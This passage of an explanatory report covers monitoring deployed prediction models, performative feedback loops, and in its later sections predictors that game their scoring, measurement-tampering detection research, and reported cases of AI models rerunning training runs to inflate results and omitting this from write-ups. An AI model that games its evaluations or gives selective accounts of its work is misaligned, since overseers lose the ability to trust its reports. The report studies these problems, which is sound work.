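| Heart disease patients from other hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% |
| A newly collected set of everyday photographs | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| Tissue slides from other hospitals | 89% | 93% | 99% |

With tissue slides, even ten cases were usually enough to detect a failure. The heart disease results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points for batches of 50. A rival method, which trains a classifier to tell old cases from new ones, detected 98 percent of the heart disease failures with 50 cases but only 4 percent of the photograph failures. Results on one kind of change are therefore weak evidence of how a method will perform on another.

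D3M also did well on the hospital model whose accuracy didn't decline over time. It raised few false alarms after 2018, and it detected the drop in accuracy when the researchers changed the patients' ages. But the researchers needed the outcomes to confirm that D3M was right when it raised no alarm after 2018.

The proof that disagreement indicates failure assumes that the true relation between inputs and outcomes is the same before and after deployment. D3M therefore can't detect a pure concept shift. With the new variant of the disease, the alternative models would disagree exactly as often as before.

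The monitor can fail even when its main assumption holds. If the original model isn't accurate enough, the alternatives may disagree with it as much on familiar cases as on new ones. Nguyen and colleagues proved that the detection rate is then at most roughly on the order of the false alarm rate, however many cases the monitor examines. Fixing this requires a more accurate original model, so the monitor may be least reliable when the original model is inaccurate, which is when users most need it.

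### What monitoring teams watch

Many organisations have to work with such indirect signals, known as proxies. For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues held seven focus groups with 37 practitioners at six organisations in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and online retail. In six of the sessions, teams mainly watched statistics about the model's predictions. One team, for example, knew that about 5 percent of its predictions should be positive, and would treat a jump to 20 percent as a sign of trouble. Participants in only three sessions described tracking accuracy, which they could do only when outcomes were available, and some outcomes arrived too late to be useful. Many teams relied on colleagues to notice odd results.

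Watching predictions is useful because faults in the data, such as missing values or tables that have stopped updating, often change the predictions visibly. These faults were the most common failures in six of the seven sessions. Even so, one team took a few months to notice that a faulty filter was excluding a quarter of its data. Watching many signals also produced false alarms. One team reduced them by acting only when several signals changed together, such as more missing values and a shift in predictions.

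*From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 94 studies, concluded that some shifts in the data are harmless and some failures cause no detectable shift. In one of its examples, a website's visits from younger users suddenly drop. The cause could be the temporary effect of a marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers, a real change in behaviour caused by a competitor's sale, or a fault in the data. An engineer should wait in the first case, retrain the model in the second and repair the data in the third, but can't tell from an alert alone which case it is.

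In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources and counted how many reported each monitoring problem and how many offered a way to address it. Fifteen reported that ground truth was late or missing, and eight addressed this, mainly with proxies. Nine reported difficulty detecting and measuring drift, and 18 addressed it. The field has therefore put more effort into measuring change in the data than into finding out whether the predictions are still right. The review treats how far the proxies can be trusted as an open problem.

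There is also little evidence that monitoring works. Of the 78 sources that presented a method or tool, 45 gave no formal evaluation, 24 tested it offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine evaluated it in live use. Many of the unevaluated sources were websites for commercial tools, so the count may reflect how vendors market their tools more than how well the best available methods have been tested.

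Waiting for outcomes delays the detection of failures. If a lender learns after a year whether a borrower has repaid, this month's accuracy figure describes decisions made a year ago, and a sudden failure could affect a year of loans before it shows up in the figure. Proxies are useful during that wait because they can detect many faults within hours. But a team can learn how well a proxy tracks accuracy only by comparing the two on cases with known outcomes, and it has to repeat the comparison as conditions change. Some outcomes never arrive because, as Naveed and colleagues note, acting on a prediction can remove the label that would have tested it.

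## What happens to the evidence when predictions change outcomes?

When acting on a prediction changes the outcome instead of removing it, the outcome still arrives on time and looks like ordinary evidence. Suppose a music service predicts how many thousand plays a song will get each day, and promotes the song in proportion to the prediction. Without a prediction there is no promotion, and the song averages 10 thousand plays. Promotion adds half the predicted number:

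average outcome = 10 + 0.5 × prediction

The service first predicts 10, based on plays before it promoted the song. Each month it retrains on the latest counts, so its next prediction is the previous month's average.

| Month | Prediction | Average outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| 2 | 15 | 17.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 18.75 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 19.38 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 19.98 | 19.99 | 0.01 |

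The prediction converges on 20, because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. From then on it matches the data perfectly, and retraining leaves it unchanged. But the song gets twice as many plays as it would if the service predicted nothing. Anyone who saw only the falling error would think the model was learning how popular the song is.

### Where retraining leads

A prediction is performative when it influences the outcome it predicts. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), whose paper founded the study of performativity in machine learning, describe it with a distribution map. The map gives the data, both inputs and outcomes, that would result from deploying each possible model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* gives an example of an input changing, in which a family discovers that a model uses the number of books at home to predict a student's success and buys more books.

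A model is performatively stable if it fits the data produced by its own deployment at least as well as any other model would. In the song example, the only stable prediction is 20. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved that retraining converges on a single stable point if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the measure of error is suitably smooth and curved. When the model predicts an average and is judged by squared error, each retraining multiplies the gap between the prediction and the stable point by the influence factor (0.5 in the song example), so that factor must be between −1 and 1 for retraining to converge.

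With a factor of 1.5, the predictions run 10, 25, 47.5, 81.25, and the errors grow from 15 to 22.5 to 33.75. A dead reckoning error with the same factor grows just as fast, but it grows because measurements are missing. Here an accurate measurement arrives every month, and each retraining makes the next error larger. If the service has only enough listeners for 100 thousand plays a day, the growth stops there. The prediction then settles at 100 and is perfectly accurate, but the song gets ten times as many plays as it would by itself.

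Retraining can also alternate forever between two predictions. In another of the paper's examples, the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half, and 1 if it is lower. A road behaves roughly like this if drivers avoid it whenever the forecast says it will be busy. A forecast of 1 (busy) empties the road, so the retrained forecast is 0, which fills it again, and no forecast comes true. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount a result from the 1950s showing that when the outcome changes continuously with the prediction, within a fixed range, at least one prediction would come true if published. The result doesn't apply to the road example because the outcome jumps at one half.

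A stable prediction does not always have the lowest error after deployment. *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues, 2025) studies events whose probability is a weighted mix of the prediction and the natural probability. Suppose the two have equal weight and the event would naturally happen 60 percent of the time. A prediction of 60 percent is then correct and changes nothing. By the paper's formulas, a prediction of 100 percent raises the actual probability to 80 percent but cuts the average squared error from 0.24 to 0.20, because a more one-sided outcome is easier to predict. Choosing the model with the lowest error after deployment can therefore mean choosing one that pushes outcomes toward an extreme.

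### Two songs with the same record

Suppose a second song spreads by word of mouth and promotion doesn't affect it. Each month its plays close half the remaining gap to 20 thousand, rising from 10 to 15, then 17.5, then 18.75. The service again predicts the previous month's average. Every prediction, outcome and error matches the table, so no analysis of these records can distinguish the songs. But if the service stopped predicting, the first song would fall back to 10 thousand, while the second would stay near 20 thousand.

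In the previous section's example of a new disease variant, fresh outcomes were enough to tell the two possible worlds apart. Here the outcomes are already fresh, complete and accurate, but the service needs to know what would have happened under a different prediction, and its records contain only one prediction for each month. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable point to an echo chamber because the data there never give a reason to doubt the model.

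### An alert that prevents what it predicts

When people act to prevent a predicted outcome, they can make a correct prediction look wrong. Suppose a hospital alert correctly identifies 100 patients who each have a 40 percent risk of septic shock under usual care. Doctors treat all of them, the treatment halves the risk, and 20 patients go into shock. The model predicted 40, so it appears to overestimate the risk by a factor of two. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, the patient's blood pressure doesn't drop, and the model looks worse than it did in tests before the hospital used it.

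The more effectively people act on a model's predictions, the less accurate the model appears. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* demonstrates this with a published model based on hospital records. The researchers marked some flagged but untreated patients as treated. For some of these patients who had suffered the bad outcome, they changed the records to show that treatment had prevented it. As treatment became more frequent and more effective, the model's AUC fell significantly, although its predictions of what would happen without the extra treatment were exactly as good as before.

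A hospital that takes the fall at face value might retrain the model on the new data. Suppose the alert goes off at a predicted risk of 30 percent or more:

| Version of the model | Predicted risk | Alert and treatment | Patients in shock, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% | yes | 20 |
| After one retraining | 20% | no | 40 |
| After two retrainings | 40% | yes | 20 |

The first retraining fits the model to the latest data and removes the alert, so 20 more patients in every 100 go into shock. The second retraining restores the alert, and the third would remove it again. Keeping the old data doesn't solve the problem, because the pooled estimate would hover around 30 percent and the alert would still switch on and off. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* warns that such updates can remove the signals that made a model useful.

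The problem can also carry over from one model to its successor. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* describes this problem in SPARRA, a score that estimates Scottish patients' risk of an emergency hospital admission. When researchers developed version 4, family doctors could already see version 3 scores and might act on them. If a doctor prevented an admission, the record would understate the risk that patient would have faced without the doctor's help. If a hospital then relied on the new score and withdrew that help, the patient could need emergency admission after all.

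### Better accuracy, worse outcomes

A self-fulfilling prediction can look better as it does more harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. A medical centre wants to treat fewer people because the therapy has side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and reserves the therapy for patients with the longest predicted survival. Those patients have slow-growing tumours, which respond less well to radiotherapy than fast-growing ones.

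Suppose half the patients have slow tumours and half have fast ones. When everyone received radiotherapy, 70 percent of those with slow tumours and 50 percent of those with fast tumours survived six months. The therapy made no difference to survival for slow tumours and raised it by 20 percentage points for fast ones. Under the new policy, survival stays at 70 percent for slow tumours and falls to 30 percent for fast ones. The model now separates survivors from non-survivors more clearly, so its AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.70.

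In this simple setting, a change in AUC can still show whether patients are doing better or worse, provided the reader knows how they were treated before deployment. If doctors previously treated everyone and now treat only patients with a good outlook, a higher AUC means that the patients who lost treatment are doing worse. If doctors previously treated nobody and now treat only high-risk patients, a lower AUC means that treatment is helping. van Amsterdam and colleagues derived these rules for a model with one yes-or-no input, assuming that the mix of patients doesn't change. A rise in AUC can therefore mean that patients are doing better or worse, depending on the earlier treatment policy and on which patients the hospital now treats.

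The paper has a similar result for calibration. A model is well calibrated if 40 percent of patients with a predicted risk of 40 percent have the event, and likewise for other risks. In the same setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has changed nothing. If it had led them to treat a group differently, and the treatment had worked, that group's event rate would have moved away from the prediction.

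### Outcomes nobody observes

A lender that refuses an application never learns whether the applicant would have repaid. Statisticians call such an outcome censored, and they call the resulting gap in the data the selective labels problem. *Hidden Tails* (2026) assembled the 2012 records of LendingClub, an American online lender. Of 390,644 applications, 53,367 led to loans, and 8,644 of those borrowers defaulted, or about 16 percent. The other 337,277 applications have no repayment record. Unless we assume something about the people LendingClub refused, the default rate if it had lent to everyone could be anywhere from 2 to 89 percent.

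Data on similar borrowers can narrow that range only where such borrowers exist. None of the 180,903 applications with credit scores below 660 led to a loan, so any estimate for these applicants has to extrapolate from people with higher scores. Even where scores overlap, the records for loans and refused applications differ. For example, LendingClub's credit department may have reduced the amount recorded for a loan, while a refused application shows the full amount requested.

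Censoring also makes some mistakes last longer than others. A model that wrongly approves a group of applicants can correct itself because their defaults appear in the next training data, but if it wrongly refuses a group, no repayments appear to correct the error. Lenders try to fill the gap with "reject inference", which *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes as imputing the missing outcomes, for example by extrapolating from accepted applicants or giving some of them more weight. These methods can be reasonable, but they can't reveal a difference between accepted and refused applicants that the lender never recorded. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) reports that Kreditech, a German lender, collected direct evidence by granting some loans without scoring the applicants, so its sample includes people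 whom its scoring model would normally have refused.

### Watching the untreated patients

When a hospital treats patients because of an alert, their outcomes under usual care are censored, meaning nobody sees them. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024) explain in *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* why checking the model only on untreated patients can mislead, even though treatment can't have changed their outcomes. Untreated patients mostly have low predicted risks, and the mix of patients in this group changes as doctors come to trust the model more or less.

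Suppose a model predicts no event for 100 patients with a 10 percent risk and an event for 100 patients with a 60 percent risk. It will be wrong for 10 patients in the first group and 40 in the second. If doctors treat 20 of the high-risk patients, the model is wrong for 23 percent of the untreated patients. If they later trust it more and treat 80, that error rate falls to 15 percent, although the model hasn't improved. If the model has also deteriorated, so that only 30 percent of the high-risk group would have the event without treatment, the error rate with 80 treated is 20 percent, still lower than at the start.

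Feng and colleagues propose comparing patients only with others at the same predicted risk. In the example, the event rate among untreated high-risk patients would fall from 60 to 30 percent, however many of them doctors treated. They proved that this comparison is valid under either of two conditions:

- **No hidden selection.** Among patients with the same predicted risk, the doctors' choice of whom to treat is unrelated to who would have had the event without treatment.
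- **Constant selection.** Doctors may pick out the sicker patients at each risk level, so the untreated ones do better than the group as a whole, but the size of this gap doesn't change over time. A change in the event rate then still indicates a change in the model's performance.

Their monitor is a version of the CUSUM chart, a standard tool in industrial quality control. For each untreated patient, it calculates how far the outcome differs from what would be expected based on earlier patients at that predicted risk. It adds up these differences from every possible starting date and takes the largest total. To set the alarm limit, it simulates many sequences of outcomes in which nothing has changed and finds how large the total gets by chance. The limit adapts to the mix of untreated patients, so a change in doctors' trust shouldn't trigger an alarm by itself.

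In simulations, a monitor that tracked the overall error rate raised far too many false alarms when trust changed, while the new monitor's false alarm rate stayed close to its target. But the new monitor detected deterioration more slowly when trust was high and the deterioration mainly affected high-risk patients, because few of them remained untreated. A rival method gives extra weight to the few untreated high-risk patients so that they also represent the treated ones. It detected nothing when trust was high, even though the researchers gave it the exact probabilities of treatment. When doctors' hidden selection changed at the same time as the model's performance, the new monitor's chance of detecting the problem dropped by 30 percent.

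Feng and colleagues also tried the monitor on a model that predicted nausea and vomiting after surgery, using records of 2,434 patients at the University of California, San Francisco. Monitoring started in December 2019, and the alarm came in late 2020. The hospital had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, and the pandemic had changed both the kind of patients having surgery and their health, so it is plausible that the model's performance really had deteriorated. But the test assumed no hidden selection, and the study had no separate set of outcomes to confirm the alarm. A version of the model that retrained continually raised no alarm, and its AUC rose from 0.54 to 0.59, still not much better than guessing.

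What a hospital chooses to monitor also matters. In *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2024) simulated a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days, where doctors can schedule a follow-up appointment after five days. They compared a monitor that ignored the model's influence with six that allowed for it, in twelve situations. The monitor that ignored the influence was the fastest to detect problems when the whole population changed, partly because the model's apparent accuracy had already dropped at deployment, but it was among the slowest in some other cases. Among the other six, the monitors that looked for overconfident predictions in any subgroup detected problems most reliably.

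Randomly assigning follow-ups sped up detection only when the change affected patients who received one. When the change affected patients without a follow-up, randomisation slowed detection because it left fewer of them to observe. Its advantage is that monitoring no longer depends on the assumption that there was no hidden selection, which nobody can verify from ordinary records.

### Finding the influence in the log

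A log that records each prediction alongside the inputs and the outcome is necessary for measuring influence, but it may not be enough. If a bank's model always gives the same prediction for the same inputs, the log never shows two identical applicants with different predictions. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* proves that, in general, it is then impossible to separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of the inputs. The paper identifies three exceptions:

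- **Random variation.** If the system adds some noise to its predictions, similar applicants receive different ones, and a comparison of their outcomes reveals the influence.
- **Cut-offs.** If the model sorts applicants into classes, two people just on either side of a boundary are almost alike but receive different predictions. A jump in outcomes at the boundary is then due to the prediction.
- **A prediction more complex than the outcome.** Suppose repayment depends on income in a straight line, but the prediction also depends on income squared. Any curve in the outcomes must then come from the prediction.

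Without randomness, the last two work only if the effects of the inputs and of the prediction add together. An analyst usually has to assume this, and the conclusion depends more on that assumption further from a cut-off.

The researchers tested all three conditions with census data to which they had added a known influence, so they could check the answers. In each case, a second model that used the logged predictions as an extra input forecast outcomes under a new, quite different predictor about as well as a model trained on data from that predictor. A little noise was enough. When none of the conditions held, including the logged predictions made the forecasts worse. Adding noise deliberately is not always possible. A lender would have to assign interest rates partly at random, which the researchers consider incompatible with current regulation.

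Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose going further by assigning predictions entirely at random before anyone deploys a model, and then comparing outcomes. They also estimate the minimum number of cases needed in each group. For a test at the usual 5 percent significance level, it is

N = 3.84 × (2s − s²) / (2d²)

where s is the sum of the two groups' outcome rates and d is the difference between them. If 40 percent of patients have the event without an alert and 20 percent with one, s is 0.6, d is 0.2 and N is about 41. If the alert lowers the rate only to 38 percent, N is about 4,570. At these sizes the expected difference is only just significant, so a trial would miss it about half the time. An 80 percent chance of detection takes roughly twice as many cases. The method also assumes that the influence is similar for everyone. If an alert helped some patients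 and harmed others equally, the averages would match and the test would find nothing.

### Separating the model's drift from other drift

Predictions can also change which cases arrive. Spammers, for example, send more of whatever gets past the filter. An ordinary drift detector may notice that the mix of messages has changed, but not whether the filter caused it. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, designed a method called CheckerBoard to answer that question:

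1. It divides the range of an input into blocks and gives neighbouring blocks opposite predictions, regardless of what a trained model would say.
2. After a fixed number of cases, it swaps the predictions, so a block that received "1" now receives "0". Plotted over time, the pattern looks like a checkerboard.
3. For each period between swaps, it measures whether cases of each class became more or less common in each block.
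4. It tests whether these changes depend on the prediction the block received.

If the predictions influence which cases arrive, the changes should follow the swaps. Drift from another cause should not follow them unless its timing happens to match.

All the tests used simulated influence because the researchers knew of no real dataset with established influence. CheckerBoard detected moderate and strong influence in most settings, and it usually ignored sudden changes with other causes unless they came more often than the swaps. When the researchers added influence to real data on drinking water and loan approvals, CheckerBoard detected it almost every time except at the weakest level. On credit card data it failed at every level because one class made up only 0.17 percent of cases. A single detection is not conclusive, because CheckerBoard raised a false alarm in up to 20 percent of runs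 with no influence present, although each statistical test had a nominal error rate of 1 percent.

The comparison with other detectors supports the argument about accuracy. DDM, which raises an alarm when a model's error increases, missed the influence in every experiment because the influence did not increase the error and sometimes reduced it. ADWIN, which monitors the inputs, did well when paired with a model that caused drift, and did better than CheckerBoard at some drift strengths. But it can't distinguish drift caused by the model from other drift.

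A drawback of CheckerBoard is that it has to give some cases deliberately wrong predictions. It also works best early on, because once a deployed model has pushed the data to a stable state, the mix of cases stops changing and there is little left to detect. Gower-Winter and colleagues therefore suggest starting with the checkerboard pattern alone and gradually handing cases over to the model.

### When influence is the purpose

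A hospital installs a septic shock alert so that staff can prevent the shock it predicts, and removing the alert's influence on outcomes would remove that benefit. *When Predictions Shape Reality*, following work by Khosrowi, describes two opposing views of such influence. The appraisal view treats it as potentially good, while the mitigation view tries to counteract it by modelling how people will respond. Khosrowi finds neither satisfactory, because appraisal may let values shape a model in ways that undermine its credibility, and mitigation may give up real benefits.

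The choice becomes easier if the hospital stops using accuracy after deployment as its main measure, since that compares the 40 predicted cases of shock with the 20 that occurred. It needs instead to know the risk under usual care, which shows whether the alert still picks out the right patients, and the effect of using the alert, which is the difference between outcomes with and without it. In the example, the risk is 40 percent and the effect is 20 fewer cases per 100 patients. Tsoy and colleagues use a similar measure, the shift in the average outcome compared with a world where predictions have no influence. For the song, the shift is 10 thousand plays a day.

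The size of an effect doesn't show whether it is good. Preventing septic shock is clearly good, but extra plays for one song may come from other songs. Someone has to decide which outcomes count, and for whom, before the measurement can show whether the predictor is working.

Both figures depend on what happens to comparable patients without the alert, and those outcomes become scarcer as more doctors follow the alert. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) proved in *Performative Learning Theory* that there is a fundamental trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it. If doctors treat all 100 flagged patients, they prevent 20 cases of shock but can no longer observe whether the untreated risk is still 40 percent. Leaving 41 of them untreated, the minimum from the formula above, would allow about eight cases of shock that treatment could have prevented.

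## How can a model distort the instruments that judge it?

A septic shock alert changes how many patients go into shock, but its training doesn't reward it for doing so. The influence is accidental, because developers fit the model to whatever outcomes occur, whether those make it look better or worse. When training, or a choice between models, does reward a predictor for the effects of its output, any behaviour that raises the score becomes more common, whether it changes the outcome, the record of the outcome or the opinion of the person judging it. Selecting for high scores can produce this behaviour even if the model doesn't intend to deceive.

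### When accuracy rewards influence

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) traces this concern to a 2017 paper by Armstrong and O'Rorke about oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. A numerical example of Armstrong's shows how rewarded influence differs from accidental influence. A predictor announces a number between −5 and 5. People's reactions to the announcement determine both the average outcome and the variance around it. The average squared error is the squared gap between the forecast and the average outcome, plus that variance.

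| Forecast | Average outcome | Standard deviation of outcome | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −8 | 0 | 9 |
| −3 | −4 | 0 | 1 |
| −2.5 | −3 | 0 | 0.25 |
| −2 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |

Two forecasts, −2 and 4, come true on average. Suppose the predictor ignores its own influence and always forecasts the average of past outcomes. If it starts above −2, its forecast nearly always moves up to 4, where its error is the largest in the table. If it starts below −2, its forecast falls to −5, the lowest it can make, and stays there. It doesn't settle at −2 because the influence factor there is 2, which is too large for the forecasts to converge. A predictor that starts near zero therefore becomes less accurate through its own accidental influence.

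Suppose the predictor tries many forecasts and keeps the one with the lowest error. It chooses −2.5, although the outcome is then −3, because that outcome is perfectly predictable and the error is therefore lower than at either of the forecasts that come true. The predictor has brought about the most predictable outcome it can, and its score doesn't depend on whether anyone wants that outcome.

The example also includes a flaw in the scoring. A forecast of exactly 2.5 exploits it, for instance by tricking the person who records the outcome, and gets a recorded error of zero instead of about 8.9. A predictor that can announce only whole numbers can't make this forecast and ends up announcing −3 or −2. One that can announce tenths finds it and repeats it forever. Giving the predictor more options therefore lowers its recorded error but makes its forecasts useless.

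In Hudson's medical example, an intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70 percent. For one type of patient, the risk is 90 percent without extra care and 20 percent with it. No forecast can be right, because a forecast of 90 percent triggers the care and a forecast of 20 percent prevents it. Those forecasts have average squared errors of 0.65 and 0.58. The lowest possible error, 0.13, comes from forecasting exactly 70 percent, the highest forecast that doesn't trigger the care, so 90 of every 100 such patients die under the predictor with the best score.

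Ordinary scoring rules can't prevent this. They give an honest forecast the best average score only if the forecast doesn't change the outcome. They also favour one-sided outcomes, which is why a forecast of 100 percent beat the correct 60 percent in the example from Tsoy and colleagues.

### The objection from past data

Most predictors learn from records of outcomes that happened before the predictors existed. Their forecasts couldn't have changed those outcomes, so training can't have rewarded them for influence. This is a good objection to the concern about influence when a model learns once from old records and is judged only on them.

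Independent measurement is a weaker check once people act on the forecasts. Rubi and Johannes, in a post on oracles, point out that the training data contain no case where a prediction changed its outcome, so the data don't determine how a model will behave when its predictions do affect outcomes. One model might predict what would happen if nobody saw its forecast, and another what will happen once everybody has seen it. Both would fit the historical record. If investors trust the second model, they will buy when it forecasts rising share prices and sell when it forecasts falling ones, so either forecast would come true, and the old data don't determine which one the model will give. Rubi and Johannes would prefer a predictor that ignores its own effects, but they think training is unlikely to produce one by default and don't know how to make it more likely.

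Training on the results of deployment can create the incentive directly, depending on how developers use those results. If they refit the model to the latest outcomes, it behaves like the predictor that averages past outcomes. But if a company deploys three versions that always forecast −2.5, 0 and 4 respectively, and keeps the one with the lowest live error, it will keep the version that forecasts −2.5. The company has then selected for steering, even though none of the versions learned to steer. Hudson lists such selection among the ways the problem could arise, along with competition between companies and models that search for the forecast with the best expected score.

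These arguments show that an incentive exists, but not how often real predictors respond to it. One way to remove the incentive is to train only on cases where nobody saw the forecast, although those cases are scarce and may cost a lot to collect.

### Making predictors compete

A forecast influences events through the decisions people base on it, so a decision-maker could ask for a separate forecast for each possible decision. In the intensive care example, the accurate forecasts are a 20 percent risk of death with extra care and 90 percent without it. Given these forecasts, the hospital would provide the care, and the predictor's average squared error would be 0.16. But if the predictor gives the risk with extra care as 95 percent, the hospital withholds the care. The predictor is then scored only on its accurate forecast of 90 percent, and its error falls to 0.09. Nobody discovers that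 the other forecast was false, because no patient of this type receives the care.

Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that this problem has no general solution with a single predictor. If the decision-maker always takes the option that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee that it really is the best one. Hudson's solution is to use at least two predictors and score each on how much more accurate it is than the others. With two, the scores are

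A's score = A's accuracy − B's accuracy

B's score = B's accuracy − A's accuracy

The two predictors' scores always add up to zero. Steering the hospital towards a more predictable outcome is no longer enough to raise a predictor's score, because it helps both predictors equally.

Suppose both predictors make the false claim of 95 percent. The hospital withholds care, and both score zero. If A switches to the honest 20 percent, the hospital gives the care, because it acts on the most favourable forecast for each option. A's squared error is now 0.16 and B's is 0.72, so A is ahead by 0.56. A predictor also loses by exaggerating a treatment's benefits. If A claims that a useless treatment works, the hospital tries it, and B wins with an honest forecast.

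Hudson proves that once no predictor can gain by changing its forecasts, the decision-maker takes the best option and every forecast for that option is honest. The paper also proves that, among rules that treat outcomes alike, only this kind of zero-sum scoring can achieve that result. This incentive is therefore unlikely to arise by accident, so developers have to build it in.

Hudson tested the idea in a small simulated environment with eight possible actions and eight possible outcomes. A simulated user chose actions based on a model's forecasts, and training deliberately rewarded the model for influencing that choice. The experiments compared three kinds of training:

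- **Ordinary scoring.** The model became the most accurate of the three on the actions the user chose, because it steered the user towards predictable ones. Its accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the benefit to the user stopped growing.
- **Zero-sum scoring against an identical copy.** Accuracy rose on both the chosen actions and all actions, and the user's benefit kept growing.
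- **Zero-sum scoring between two slightly different forecasts from the same model.** The results were very similar to those with an identical copy.

Pretraining the model on historical data made no major difference. This helps answer the objection from past data, because a model first trained on historical data can still learn to manipulate if later training rewards it.

In a second experiment, Hudson started with a model that had already learned to manipulate. Zero-sum scoring between two different forecasts reduced the manipulation faster and further than removing the reward for it.

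The method has not been tested outside this toy setting, and the theorems assume that every predictor knows the true probabilities. Forecasts for options nobody takes can also be wrong without penalty, unless the decision-maker sometimes chooses at random among acceptable options. Most importantly, although zero-sum scoring removes the reward for making the world predictable, the scores still depend on an accurate record of the outcome. A would beat B if it could alter that record to match its own forecast.

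### Tampering with several measurements at once

Measurement tampering means making readings look good without producing the outcome they are meant to show. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early test of whether developers could detect it. Each case in the data has a text, several yes-or-no measurements and a true outcome. When every measurement is good, the case is a "real positive" if the outcome is also good and a "fake positive" if it is bad. Developers can't tell the two apart from the measurements alone.

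The cases come in two sets. Those in the trusted set are simple enough for people to be sure that the measurements are right. In the untrusted set, some measurements are misleading, and the detector's developers don't know which. This split reflects a likely situation in practice, where people can follow what a model does early in training but not after it has learned more complicated behaviour.

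The researchers start with a language model trained to predict the measurements. To do this well, it may have to work out whether the true outcome occurred and whether tampering took place. They then try to extract that information with a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. Three of their methods illustrate the approach:

- **Probing for evidence of tampering.** Some untrusted cases have conflicting measurements, which suggests a failed attempt at tampering. A probe learns to tell these cases from trusted ones, in the hope that it will also recognise successful tampering.
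- **Dirtiness probing.** A probe learns to tell trusted cases with good measurements from untrusted ones with good measurements. Fake positives may look less like the trusted cases than real positives do.
- **Probing after erasure.** The researchers remove the part of the internal activity that indicates whether all the measurements are good. They then train a probe on the trusted cases, so that it has to rely on something else, ideally the true outcome.

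Each method's score is its AUC for ranking real positives above fake ones. The results are compared with two simple baselines: one trains the model on the trusted cases alone, and the other trains it on the measurements from all cases.

| Type of case | True outcome | Measurements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short programs | whether an object is still in a vault | three automatic checks | four methods beat the baselines |
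| Stories about an AI with a profit target | whether it meets the target | three inspections of the company's finances | three probing methods beat the baselines |
| Texts edited according to rules | whether a particular condition held | three properties of the edited text | two probing methods beat the baselines |
| Answers to programming problems | whether the program is correct | five to ten tests | no method clearly beat the baselines |

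On the stories, a detector trained on the true outcomes was almost perfect, and no other method came close. The paper contradicts itself about the short programs. According to its text, none of the four successful methods came close to such a detector, but its summary table shows that all four did. On the programming problems, even the detector trained on true outcomes did poorly, probably because the model was not good at distinguishing correct programs from incorrect ones.

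This work is now mainly of historical interest. The models had 350 million to 7 billion parameters, and the researchers created the misleading cases themselves instead of observing a model that had learned to tamper. By 2026, evaluators were finding misleading results in the ordinary work of leading models.

### What models leave out of their reports

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked the models GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 to invent a better method for training AI models, giving each 3,000 hours of GPU time. Epoch AI judged their success against a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen.

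Both models struggled, then reran nearly identical training runs and benefited from the random variation between them. Suppose a useless new method scores 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 1 between runs. The best of ten runs will score about 51.5 on average, which looks like an improvement. Each score is correct, but the model has chosen which ones count. This breaks the first condition of independence, that the predictor must not choose which cases get measured.

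The models' work records show that both recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some results, while Sol's didn't mention them at all. Both write-ups also described in detail methods that did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work they drew on. Owen and Bye say that the write-ups weren't directly untrue, and that it is unclear how much of this was intentional cheating and how much was confusion or incoherent behaviour. After they removed the effect of the reruns and allowed for slower training, Sol's method achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement and Fable 5's achieved none.

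The write-ups alone would have misled a reader. Epoch AI could correct the results because it also had the models' records and the original method for comparison. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* used another outside check. AI agents worked for six days on the questions behind two unpublished papers, and the papers' human authors then reviewed the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both of the agents' papers.

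Models also seldom report interference by somebody else. The *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) altered models' answers while the models were still writing them. All 19 models assigned the text a lower probability after the change, so the alteration had registered internally, yet almost none could say what had happened. When a model did mention the anomaly, it gave an innocent explanation, such as a typo or a mistake in the user's question. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on conversations with edited histories. Some could recognise the edits when asked, but every model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1 percent of its ordinary replies. A model's failure to mention tampering is therefore very weak evidence that nobody has altered a record.

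### Reading the model instead of asking it

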